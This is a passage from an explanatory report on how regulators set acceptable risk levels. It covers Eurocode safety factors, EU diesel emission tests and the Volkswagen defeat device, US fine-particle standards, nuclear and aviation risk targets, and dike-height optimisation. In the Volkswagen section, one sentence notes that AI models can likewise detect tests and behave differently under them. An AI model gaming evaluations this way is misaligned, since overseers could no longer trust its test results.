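| Lithuania, paired equations | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

For a column in a home, the Lithuanian probability of failure is about 230 times the Bulgarian one. Lithuania accepted more than 90 percent of the recommended values, so a country can follow nearly all of them and still fall well below the target. A few parameters evidently determine most of the result. Bulgaria reached a reliability index of 5.7 for a concert hall by assuming the heaviest crowd load that the Eurocodes allow and by raising the safety factor for steel. Because each country may choose the crowd load from a broad range, it affects safety in the same way as a safety factor, even though it looks like a measurement.

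The recommended values make the column in a concert hall less reliable than the one in an office, although the target for the concert hall is higher. With the paired equations, the concert hall misses its target. In eight of the 20 countries, the authorities let designers use either the single equation or the pair, which leaves part of the choice of safety level to engineers whose clients have a reason to prefer the cheaper design.

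### Why the probabilities are notional

Nobody has observed a failure rate of 5 in a trillion; it comes from a calculation that assumes competent designers and builders, proper supervision and adequate maintenance. JCSS says its targets apply to structures as designed, not as built, and exclude failures due to human error, so a β of 3.8 doesn't allow for a misplaced decimal point or missing reinforcement.

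The probabilities also depend on the shape of the distributions far from the average, where there are few data. In the earlier example, a mean strength of 195 gave a failure probability of 1 in 14,000 with normal distributions. With lognormal distributions, which engineers often use for strength, the same means and standard deviations give a β of 3.2, or a failure probability of about 1 in 1,600. The toxicologists had the same difficulty choosing a dose-response curve, but their choice changed the answer ninetyfold, compared with about ninefold here.

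Finally, the figures are for single members. Markova and colleagues point out that a whole structure is normally more reliable than its parts, because a building usually has other ways to carry the load if one beam fails. The exceptions are structures in which one local failure quickly brings down the rest. *Reliability Requirements* concludes more generally that engineers should treat a calculated risk as a property of the analysis and its assumptions, not of the structure.

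Denmark's target shows how hard these targets can be to interpret. Its national annex sets a β of 4.3 over one year for ordinary buildings, which is equivalent to 3.3 over 50 years. Taken literally, this target allows almost seven times the failure probability that EN 1990 recommends. Yet the steel column designed with Danish values has a β of at least 4.1 in every use in the study. Danish factors may be more cautious than the target requires, or the Danish committee may have calculated β with more pessimistic assumptions than the researchers did. Determining which explanation is right would require comparing both sets of assumptions.

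The figures are still useful for comparisons. If researchers use the same assumptions for both calculations, a member with a β of 3.3 almost certainly has a smaller safety margin than the same member with a β of 4.6, even if both calculated failure probabilities are wrong.

### Choosing a factor without knowing the risk

The clauses that EN 1990 opens to national choice cover load factors and equations. The target values of the reliability index β are in an annex that is only informative. A ministry can therefore use all its legal power over safety without stating a probability. According to EN 1990, CEN's committees also set most of the factors to match long experience of building tradition, rather than starting from probabilities.

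The standard states that its recommended factors will generally give a β above 3.8. Köhler and colleagues tested this on 810 design cases covering the main materials and loads, weighted by how common each case is. The average β was 3.74 with the single equation, 3.51 with the paired equations and 3.48 with the third method. With the single equation and the same load factors throughout, β ranged from 2.4 to 4.5 (about 1 failure in 120 to 1 in 290,000), so an official who writes a factor of 1.5 into a national annex accepts that whole range of risks.

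Part of the reason is that one factor covers loads that behave very differently. Köhler and colleagues calculated the factors that would bring every case closest to a single target. They got 1.60 for people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow, while the factor for permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19. These factors nearly halved the spread between cases. On the study's assumptions, a country that uses 1.5 for all three variable loads tolerates more risk from snow than from a crowded floor, though probably no legislature decided on that difference.

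Some of the safety margin is built into the strength formulas, and load factors don't change it. Köhler and colleagues assume that masonry is on average 16 percent stronger than the standard formula predicts, and aluminium beams 27 percent stronger. A government that sets only the factors is adding its own margin to whatever margin the formula already contains.

EN 1990 also gave no criteria for choosing among the three options for the equation, as Febelcem, the Belgian cement industry's federation, noted while countries were preparing their first annexes.

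European cement and concrete associations paid for a study of the implications. The leader of CEN's team for EN 1990 did the study, and outside reviewers checked the report. The industry had a clear interest in the result, because concrete buildings are heavy and the third method saves most where permanent loads dominate.

Köhler and colleagues say that different countries have used different methods for roughly 20 years, and nobody has reported higher failure rates as a result. This suggests that none of the choices is disastrous, but it can't show that they are equally safe, because failures are so rare that it would take a very long record to detect a difference in their rates. The researchers are more worried about waste, because where β is far above the target, builders are using material that adds little safety.

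### The second generation

CEN is replacing the Eurocodes with a second generation that covers more materials, including glass, fibre-reinforced polymers and membranes. One aim is to reduce the number of nationally determined parameters. Köhler and colleagues expected publication by 2026, but CEN's *Eurocode 5* (2026), a new part on structures that combine timber and concrete, was still a draft in April 2026.

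The basic division of labour stays the same. According to *Scope of FprEN 1990*, a summary from the Italian standards body UNI, the new EN 1990 still relies mainly on partial factors. The final draft also keeps the three load equations, and national committees must again decide which one takes priority. Sousa and colleagues caution that wide acceptance of a recommended value isn't enough reason to remove the national choice, because many of these parameters concern safety, which remains a national responsibility.

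Countries now have better ways to find out what level of safety their choices imply. The Joint Research Centre's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024) sets out statistical models for loads, materials and errors in the formulas, and explains how to use them to calibrate a code. A ministry that adopts these models can calculate the reliability index β that its safety factors imply and compare it with neighbouring countries' values calculated the same way.

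### Setting the target first in the United States

American practice comes closer to choosing the risk and deriving the numbers from it. The 2022 edition of ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' national standard for loads on buildings, states its target reliabilities in the first chapter. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* gives the target β for ordinary buildings as 3.0, or about 3 failures in 100,000 a year, for kinds of failure that give some warning. That is roughly twenty times the probability behind the European target of 3.8, but the two calculations rest on different assumptions, so the comparison is of little use for judging actual buildings.

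Snow loads show how the American method works. Engineers used to multiply the snow load by one national factor, which researchers had derived from the average behaviour of snow at eight locations. That made roofs too strong in some regions and too weak in others. For the 2022 edition of its standard, ASCE used weather records to calculate the design load that would meet the target reliability at each site.

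The target varies by hazard. STRUCTURE magazine (2022) reports that ASCE 7's target for earthquakes is a 1 percent chance of collapse in 50 years, or about 2 in 10,000 a year. For other loads, the target for a single member in a building one category above ordinary is a 1.25 in 100,000 chance of failure a year, if that failure wouldn't lead to widespread damage. The accepted annual probability of a building collapsing in an earthquake is thus about sixteen times that of such a member failing under wind or snow. JCSS justifies such differences by arguing that very high reliability costs too much when a load is extremely uncertain.

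ASCE, a professional society, cannot make law. *Snow load design changes in ASCE/SEI 7-22* (Building Design+Construction, 2025) reports that ASCE's new snow maps are in the 2024 International Building Code, a model code that states and cities can adopt with their own amendments. The building code text from the Houston Permitting Center, for example, refers to ASCE's database of "risk-targeted" snow loads. ASCE has therefore chosen the probability, and whether or not a local government's members have discussed it, the government accepts it by adopting the loads.

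## How can an emissions test change the legal limit?

One body may set a pollution limit while another decides how to measure emissions against it, whereas a city that adopts a building code gets the numbers and the method of calculation together. A change in how emissions are measured can make the limit stricter or looser while the number stays the same, as happened with diesel cars in Europe.

European law allows a new diesel car to emit up to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. The European Parliament and the member governments agreed on the figure in 2007, as part of the Euro 6 standard. But a diesel engine emits far more NOx when it pulls hard up a hill than when it cruises, so how strict the limit is depends on the driving in the test.

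### The laboratory and the road

Until 2017 the test was the New European Driving Cycle. A technician put the car on rollers in a laboratory at 20 to 30°C and followed a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes, covering 11 kilometres at an average of about 34 km/h. Manufacturers knew the exact pattern and could tune the exhaust treatment to work well within it. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, published measurements from 15 modern diesel cars on real roads. On average they emitted about seven times the Euro 6 limit (about 560 mg/km).

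Volkswagen went further than tuning. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of fitting a defeat device, a part or software that weakens the emission controls in ordinary driving. Volkswagen's software tracked the steering wheel, speed, running time and air pressure. If these matched the official test, the controls worked fully. Otherwise the car switched to a setting that produced 10 to 40 times the NOx that American rules allowed. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The American limit was roughly half the European one, but a stricter limit was ineffective against a car that could detect the test, a problem that also affects tests of AI models.

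European law already banned defeat devices, with an exception for protecting the engine, and manufacturers interpreted that exception broadly. In 2022 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on software that Volkswagen had installed to replace its original defeat device. The new software cleaned the exhaust fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33°C. That range covers every laboratory test, since these are run at 20 to 30°C, but much of Europe is outside it for much of the year. The court held that the new software was also a defeat device, and that protecting the engine couldn't justify one that would operate for most of the year.

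### The conformity factor

The Commission responded by adding road tests. A tester fixes portable instruments to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway traffic. Because the car's speed varies with the traffic, nobody can tune the car to a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018), these tests were meant to correct for unrealistic laboratory results and to thwart rigged software.

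The Commission also had to decide what counted as a pass. It multiplied the laboratory limit by a number called the conformity factor, as DieselNet's *EU court rejects “excessively high” RDE NOx limits* (2018) explains:

on-road limit = 80 mg/km × conformity factor

The factor has changed several times since the Commission first set it in 2016:

| Conformity factor | On-road limit (mg/km) | Allowance above 80 | Compulsory for new types of car |
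|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 168 | 88 | From September 2017 |
| 1.5 | 120 | 40 | Planned for 2020, but replaced before then |
| 1.43 | 114 | 34 | From January 2020 |
| 1.10 | 88 | 8 | From September 2023 |

The Commission defended its factors as allowances for statistical and technical uncertainty. Some allowance is reasonable, because portable instruments drift and shake and are less accurate than laboratory ones. But the Commission's rule set the margin for the instruments at 0.5, or 40 mg/km. The factor of 2.1 allowed 88 mg/km above the limit, so at least 48 mg/km was unrelated to measurement. That extra allowance gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars, which the Commission granted after industry lobbying, as BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* reports.

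The other 40 milligrams are harder to classify. The Commission later cut this margin to 34 milligrams and then to 8, as instruments improved and its scientists collected more data on instrument errors. The original margin therefore probably included both real uncertainty and caution in the manufacturers' favour.

Even when the measurement error is estimated honestly, regulators must still decide who should bear it. Suppose the instruments have a random error with a standard deviation of 8 mg/km. With a pass mark of 80, a car that truly emits 80 fails half the time. Raising the mark to 96 lets that car pass about 98 percent of the time, but a car that truly emits 96 now passes half the time. A mark of 64 would fail nearly every car above the limit, but it would also fail a car that truly emits 70 about three times in four. The Commission gave the whole allowance to the manufacturers. It could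 have reduced the problem by averaging several trips, since four trips halve the random error.

Another multiplier in the rules attracted less attention. If part of the trip takes place in harsher conditions, such as a few degrees below freezing, the tester divides the emissions from that part by 1.6. A car emitting 190 mg/km in those conditions would have counted as emitting 119 mg/km, just inside the on-road limit set by a factor of 1.5.

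There was a decent case for phasing in the limit. The road test was much harder to pass than the old one, and manufacturers can't redesign an engine in a few months. Going from 560 mg/km to 168 would also have cut a fleet's real emissions by 70 percent, which the laboratory limit of 80 had not achieved. But this doesn't show that the Commission had the power to phase in the limit through a testing rule.

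### Paris, Brussels and Madrid

Three cities argued that the Commission was using the factor to modify the emission limits, which it had no power to do (Tatì, 2019). In December 2018 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, agreed. It held that the limit of 80 was an "essential element" of the law that Parliament and the governments had passed, and that this law required cars to meet the limit in real driving. The Commission could set procedures and tests but could not amend the limit.

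The judges also considered whether measurement error could excuse the gap. They held that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, a gap this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the Euro 6 standard at all. The arithmetic supports this conclusion. If the instruments can be wrong by at most 40 mg/km, a car that reads 165 mg/km passes even though it emits at least 125 mg/km.

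Parliament had a chance to stop the factor. *Ruling stops license to pollute* (2018), a press release from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, says that the group objected in 2016 but failed to get the majority it needed. The Commission could therefore claim some political consent, but declining to veto a technical regulation is a much weaker form of consent than voting for a limit of 168, and few voters would have recognised that Parliament was accepting that limit.

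The General Court annulled only the on-road limits and left the test procedure standing. To avoid a legal gap, it kept the limits in force for 12 months after the end of any unsuccessful appeal. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed and won. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022) explains that the cities had no right to bring the case. To challenge a regulation of this kind, a city must show that it directly affects the city's legal position. The three cities had argued that the regulation stopped them from banning cars that passed the test. The judges replied that the law in question governs the sale of cars, not their later use, and that cities could still restrict traffic to protect the environment.

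So the annulment never took effect, and the Court of Justice didn't decide whether a testing rule may raise a limit. The General Court's reasoning on that point is persuasive but has no legal force. The cities lost the case, but the Court of Justice confirmed that they still had the power they had feared losing.

### Euro 7

By then the factor was shrinking anyway, and at 1.10 it is close to a true allowance for error. Under the 2024 law, the next standard, Euro 7, was due to apply to new types of car from 29 November 2026. The Commission had proposed a limit of 60 mg/km for all cars. Parliament and the governments kept 80 mg/km for diesels, so this time elected politicians openly chose the more lenient limit.

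Euro 7 also requires cars to carry equipment that monitors their emissions throughout their lives. This should make it much harder for a car to pass one test and pollute afterwards, although the manufacturer still builds the equipment. The Commission still writes the detailed test procedures, which is sound as long as somebody outside the Commission checks how much of any future margin is measurement error. The cities' case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to get a court to check this.

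### Setting an American air quality standard

The United States has a different arrangement for outdoor air. Congress wrote no number into the Clean Air Act. It told the head of the EPA, the Administrator, to choose one, and the same agency approves the instruments that measure the air. The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these standards, sets out the steps:

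1. The EPA lists a pollutant and publishes "criteria" for it, meaning the latest science on how different amounts affect health. Agency staff prepare this as an Integrated Science Assessment.
2. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, reviews the criteria and the existing standard and recommends changes.
3. The Administrator proposes a level, takes comments from the public and makes the final choice. An Administrator who departs from the committee's advice in any important respect must explain why.

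The EPA must repeat the full review every five years. The Administrator must set the level they judge "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". The Clean Air Act doesn't express that margin as a probability of illness, whereas a reliability index corresponds to the probability that a beam will fail.

Industry has long wanted the EPA Administrator to consider cost when setting national air quality standards. As the D.C. Circuit recounts, the Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that the Clean Air Act "unambiguously bars cost considerations" at that stage. The Court also rejected the argument that the Act was unconstitutional because it gave the EPA too much discretion. States can consider cost and feasibility later, when they plan how to meet a standard, and so can the EPA when it decides how strictly to enforce it.

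This separation is less clear in practice. The justices described fine particles as harmful at any concentration above zero, so only a standard of zero would remove all the harm. Justice Breyer agreed that the EPA couldn't consider cost, but wrote separately that the Act doesn't require the agency to remove every risk, however slight, to the point of ruining industry. The Administrator must set a limit above zero, but may not justify it by the cost of going lower.

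### Two readings of the evidence on fine particles

Fine particles, or PM2.5, measure less than 2.5 micrometres across and come from sources such as fires, engines and power plants. The EPA set its first annual standard for them in 1997, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³), and lowered it to 12 in 2013. It then made two opposite decisions about the standard within four years.

In 2020 the Administrator kept the standard at 12. Some members of the advisory committee thought the evidence for deaths and serious illness too uncertain, while others pointed to studies that found harm even in places below 12. The Administrator averaged the mean particle levels from the main American studies based on monitors. The result was 13.5, above the existing standard, which suggested that 12 was low enough.

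In 2024 the next Administrator looked at the lowest average in the key American studies instead of the middle one. The lowest was 9.3, from a study published since the last review, and the new standard was 9. The committee, whose members were mostly new, had unanimously found a standard of 12 inadequate. A majority recommended 8 to 10, and a minority recommended 10 to 11.

New evidence explains part of the change. The D.C. Circuit notes that several of the later studies handled confounding factors better, and that one of the two members who stayed on the committee had supported 12 before and now rejected it. But choosing between the middle study and the lowest one is a decision about how much evidence of harm the public must have before the government acts, not a finding about particles. It also makes the standard depend on where researchers have done studies. The national average fell from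 13.5 to 7.6 µg/m³ in the first two decades of this century, according to the Office of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, and future studies of this cleaner air could bring the lowest average down further.

Where the EPA measures also matters, because an area must meet the standard at its dirtiest monitor, while a study's average describes more typical air. Industry groups pointed out that, by the EPA's own analysis, a standard 15 to 18 percent above a study's average would generally keep exposures below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. For the study with an average of 9.3, that would be a standard of about 10.7 to 11. The Administrator still chose 9, to protect people who live near the dirtiest monitors. The court found this reasonable but said the evidence would have allowed other decisions too.

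### A standard that the EPA stopped defending

A new administration took office in January 2025 and dismissed the whole advisory committee within days, as The Hill's *EPA dismisses clean air, science advisory boards* reports. In November 2025 the EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down its own 2024 standard, arguing that the agency had skipped the "thorough review" the Act requires and had ignored costs.

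On 26 June 2026 the court unanimously upheld the standard. It ruled that the EPA must carry out the thorough review every five years but not for a revision in between, and that *Whitman* still barred the agency from considering costs when setting limits. Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* points out that a victory in court would have let the EPA drop the standard without a rulemaking, in which it would have had to answer public comments and justify the change.

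Kentucky and 24 other states have asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. They argue that quick revisions give changes in political opinion too much weight compared with science. The concern is fair, and an Administrator who wanted a looser standard could presumably also act between reviews. Any revision must still rest on the evidence and survive in court, but the judges defer heavily to the EPA on science. *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce filed their own petition on the same day in August.

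The advisory committee is a weaker check than it looks, because the Administrator appoints it. An Administrator who can't cite costs can still choose advisers who find the evidence of harm less convincing. The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* reports that the Biden administration dismissed and replaced the members in 2021, though it brought back two of them. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that the panel the EPA announced in March 2026 includes no academic researchers, who usually make up most of it.

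### Which readings count

States must plan to clean up the air in areas that exceed the standard of 9 only after the EPA declares which areas those are. The agency missed its deadline of 6 February 2026. In July a federal court in California ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027, according to *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. The EPA gave notice of its intended approach in October.

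The dispute is now about the measurements. A widely used monitor, the Teledyne T640, may read too high. The EPA first approved a correction for the monitors, and in 2024 it applied that correction to all their earlier data, as ELR's *89 FR 42874* records. Suppose a county's monitor showed 9.4 but had been reading 5 percent high. The corrected figure would be just under 9, and the county would comply without any change in its air. If the bias is real, this correction makes the standard more accurate, unlike most of the allowance in Europe's factor of 2.1. An agency aiming only for accuracy would correct a monitor that reads low just as readily.

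States may ask the EPA to disregard readings from exceptional events such as wildfires. Nine states gave such events as their reason for not listing counties with high readings, according to *Assessing 2024 PM2.5 Standard Implementation So Far*, a report by the environmental law group Earthjustice. The readings were accurate, and people breathed the smoke. The argument for excluding them is that states can't control wildfires, which is an argument about feasibility. *Whitman* bars the EPA from considering feasibility when it sets the limit of 9, but feasibility still affects which days officials count. The effect could be large, because the states' petition cites an EPA estimate that wildland fires produce 44 percent of fine particles.

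*PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that, as of mid-November 2026, the standard was still in force and the Supreme Court had not decided whether to hear the case. Even if the limit stays the same, the EPA's decisions about monitors and smoke will determine how many counties have to act on it.

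## How do regulators arrive at an acceptable level of risk?

The Clean Air Act tells the head of the EPA to leave an adequate margin of safety but gives no number for it. Regulators in other fields have had to write a number down. Some looked at the dangers that people already live with, some divided up an accident rate, and some compared the cost of protection with the damage it prevents. Their numbers are hard to compare at first sight, because each one limits something different:

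| Method | Number | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Chosen risks about 1,000 times imposed ones | Deaths per hour of exposure |
| Comparison with existing risks | 0.1 percent of the risk from other causes | Yearly risk of death for the average neighbour of an American reactor |
| Tolerability bands | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Yearly risk of death for any member of the British public from one plant |
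| Shared accident rate | 1 in a billion | Each catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft, per flight-hour |
| Balancing costs | 1 in 15,000 in the example below | Yearly chance of a flood behind one dike |

### What people already put up with

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from everyday statistics. He assumed that society had found a tolerable balance between the risks and benefits of older technologies by trial and error, so records of deaths and spending would show that balance. This method is called revealed preference. *Revealed Preferences*, by Otway and Cohen, describes the alternative of surveying people.

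Starr plotted deaths per hour of exposure against the money value of the benefit. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from things they chose to do, such as skiing, than from things imposed on them. Accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as dangerous. The risk of death in popular sports was close to the average risk of dying from disease, about one in a million per hour. Dividing that by 1,000 gives one in a billion per hour for an imposed risk, or about 1 in 110,000 a year for someone constantly exposed.

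This method infers consent from the risks people already put up with, without asking them. That is reasonable only if they knew the risk and could have avoided it. A miner who took the only job in the valley is counted as accepting the risk of mining, and regulators then use that data to set the limit for the next generation.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon or their spouses, to rate 30 activities and technologies in a survey. The respondents thought most of the current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already found a tolerable balance. They accepted more risk from voluntary activities and from those they thought more beneficial. But they also accepted more when the risk was familiar, controllable or well understood, so Starr's factor of 1,000 may reflect several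 things besides choice. Such a small, narrow sample can't set a national standard, but the ranking of risks had hardly changed when researchers repeated the survey almost 40 years later with a more diverse group.

Starr later worked at a research institute funded by electric utilities and proposed risk limits for reactors. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, records them as they stood in 1981. The upper limit was a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, roughly what people accept in routine living. The design target was 1 in 100 million, a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. Both figures were based on everyday risks, but they differed by a factor of 10,000, so someone still had to choose between them.

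### One-tenth of one percent

The law that governs American nuclear reactors requires "adequate protection" of the public but doesn't define it. For two decades regulators relied on cautious assumptions and layers of backup, and they had no method for estimating the remaining risk until 1975. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own inquiry both told the agency to explain what level of safety it was aiming for.

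In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety offered a trial set of limits based partly on the risks of coal, the main alternative to nuclear power. The committee estimated that air pollution from coal plants killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It therefore proposed that a reactor cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and preferably fewer than two. A limit set this way depends heavily on which alternative is used, and a comparison with solar panels would give a much stricter limit.

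The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, public interest groups and universities. It published a proposal for comment in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted the final goals in 1986. Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to an average neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of fatal cancer. In the 1980s, accidents of all kinds killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer killed about 2 in 1,000. The goals therefore allowed an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year for sudden death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer.

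Many industry commenters wanted 1 percent. The Commission said that 0.1 percent was low enough for people near a plant to have "no special concern". This is a prediction about how neighbours feel, and there is reason to doubt it, because the Oregon respondents had ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 items. The Commission also thought that an addition larger than 0.1 percent might be insignificant.

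Regulators also made a less conspicuous choice about which neighbours to count. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, and the final version over everyone within 10. The smaller circle leaves out distant people who would receive little radiation, so the average risk is higher and the same 0.1 percent is harder to meet.

If regulators use existing risks as the yardstick, a rise in road deaths also raises the permitted risk from reactors. This raises an odd fairness problem, because the people living near the reactors gain nothing from the change. They also did not directly consent to the risk, although they could comment on the proposal like everyone else in the country.

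The NRC's advisers recommended using the goals to judge whether the agency's rules were strict enough, rather than to license particular plants, because nobody could calculate a plant's risk precisely. The goals are not regulations, so plant owners comply with rules about pumps and containment, not with a numerical risk limit.

### Tolerable, which is less than acceptable

Britain arrived at its risk limits through public inquiries into new reactors. After leading the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, whose revised 1992 edition distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who tolerate a risk live with it for some benefit, and expect someone to keep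 it under control and reduce it where possible.

HSE began with workers and found that the highest risk of death any large group ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year. It reasoned that the public should bear at most a tenth of that, or 1 in 10,000, and noted that this happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic. It called a risk of 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable" because a risk that small, about the same as that of electrocution at home, doesn't change how people behave. For new nuclear stations, it added a benchmark of 1 in 100,000, which a second inspector, Michael Barnes, had proposed at the inquiry into Hinkley Point C.

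The choice of a tenth rests only on the view that the public deserves more protection than paid workers. That view is sensible, but it would also justify a fifth or a fiftieth.

HSE's figure is the yearly risk of death to any individual member of the public from one plant. If 10,000 neighbours all faced the maximum risk, the plant would kill one of them a year on average. The American goals, by contrast, protect the average person in a circle around the plant, so a few people at the fence can face a higher risk than the goal sets. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which proposes similar limits for AI, gives the British figures per plant-year, which could suggest a limit on the chance that a plant kills anyone at all.

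Between the two British figures, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE takes this to mean that the operator must pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose that 5,000 people each run a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and a new filter would halve it. Over 40 years the filter would save one life. If officials value that life at £2 million and consider a cost grossly disproportionate when it exceeds three times the benefit, the operator must install the filter if it costs up to £6 million. With a factor of ten, the limit rises to £20 million. Much of the actual level of safety therefore depends on this factor, which HSE doesn't fix, saying only that it should grow as the risk approaches the upper limit.

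HSE wrote that final judgements belong to the people who bear the risk, and that Parliament and the public must weigh the benefits. By July 1988, 24 organisations and individuals had commented on the first version, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament. Two long public inquiries also examined the standards, so the process was more open than the 24 responses suggest. But HSE later applied the same framework to risks from all kinds of work, so it now affects many people who had no reason to follow a debate about reactors.

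The law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but the risk figures are still policy. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, which the government commissioned, argues that ALARP has led inspectors and operators to pursue ever smaller risks at high cost. The taskforce wants a new commission to define acceptable risk and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, believes the government must set the national standard rather than individual regulators. The taskforce also wants to drop the test of gross disproportion. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* notes that a court had already called that test an "unjustified gloss" on the law, which requires only what is reasonably practicable.

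A good argument for moving the decision to ministers is that they can consider avoided carbon emissions when deciding how much risk the country should tolerate. A nuclear inspector is not allowed to do this in an individual decision. By the taskforce's figures, one of the reactors under construction at Hinkley Point could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. The danger is that a government in a hurry to build will accept more risk.

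Ministers told the UK Parliament in March 2026 that an independent panel would review how regulators and industry interpret the framework. The panel was due to report by June, and the government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. At the end of September, the clarification of the risk definitions was more than 90 days late, Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*. Meanwhile, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now does HSE's nuclear work, had gone ahead with a public consultation on its assessment principles. It expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

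Those principles turn the general figures into targets a designer can use. ONR's upper target for the radiation dose to anyone off the site is 1 millisievert for a fault likely to occur more than once in 1,000 years, and 100 millisieverts for faults rarer than once in 10,000 years. An engineer can design a valve to meet such a target without discussing what risk of death is tolerable.

### One in a billion flight-hours

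Aviation regulators started from accidents that had already happened. European certification guidance explains the arithmetic behind the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour:

1. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight-hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. New designs should do no worse.
3. An aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could prevent continued safe flight and landing. Sharing the total equally gives each of them one in a billion.

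The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. Regulators needed a number because without one, nobody could judge whether a hydraulic system was safe enough until engineers had analysed every other system on the aircraft. But the overall risk then depends on how many failure conditions the aircraft actually has. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would average three accidents per 10 million hours, even though every system had passed.

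The limit therefore looks much stricter than it is. If there is one accident per 10 million flight hours and everyone aboard dies, a passenger who flies ten hours a year has a 1 in a million chance of dying from a system failure that year, which is HSE's "broadly acceptable" level. For a pilot who flies 800 hours a year, the chance is 1 in 12,500. These figures exclude pilot error, weather and other causes.

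Like Starr's work, the derivation treats the past record as a level of risk that the public had accepted, and it doesn't rely on consulting passengers. Passengers at least choose to fly and benefit from the trip, but people under the flight path do neither. The limit is also the same for an aircraft with 50 seats and one with 500, even though a crash of the larger one could kill ten times as many people.

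### The height of a dike

On 1 February 1953 the North Sea broke through the Dutch dikes and killed more than 1,800 people. The government appointed a committee to plan better defences, and the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out how high a dike should be for the committee. In his 1956 paper, he calculated the height that minimizes the total cost and derived the acceptable flood probability from that height, rather than starting with a tolerable risk.

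Raising the dike by h metres costs kh. This lowers the yearly probability of a flood from p₀ to p₀e^(−αh), where α measures how quickly extreme water levels become rarer with height. Each flood causes damage V, so the expected damage per year is the probability times V. Future losses count for less than present ones, at a discount rate δ, and an endless series of equal yearly losses is worth one year's loss divided by δ. The total to minimise is

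kh + p₀e^(−αh)V/δ

At the best height, the next centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as it saves. Setting the derivative to zero gives k = αp₀e^(−αh)V/δ, and therefore

h* = (1/α) ln(αp₀V/δk)

For example, a dike might have a flood probability of 0.01 a year, potential damage of 10 billion euros, a discount rate of 0.02, a cost of 100 million euros per metre of added height and an α of 3 per metre. The fraction in brackets is then 150. Its logarithm is about 5.01, and dividing this by α shows that the dike should be 1.67 metres higher. This lowers the flood probability to 0.01/150, or 1 in 15,000 a year. The work costs 167 million euros and leaves expected damage with a present value of 33 million, compared with 5 billion if the dike is not raised.

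Substituting h* back into the flood probability gives δk/αV, so the starting probability p₀ drops out. A weak dike needs more work than a strong one but should end up equally safe. The other inputs do affect the final risk:

| Change from the example | Rise (m) | Flood probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Existing dike twice as likely to fail | 1.90 | 1 in 15,000 |
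| Discount rate doubled to 0.04 | 1.44 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Building cost doubled | 1.44 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Damage of 1 billion instead of 10 | 0.90 | 1 in 1,500 |

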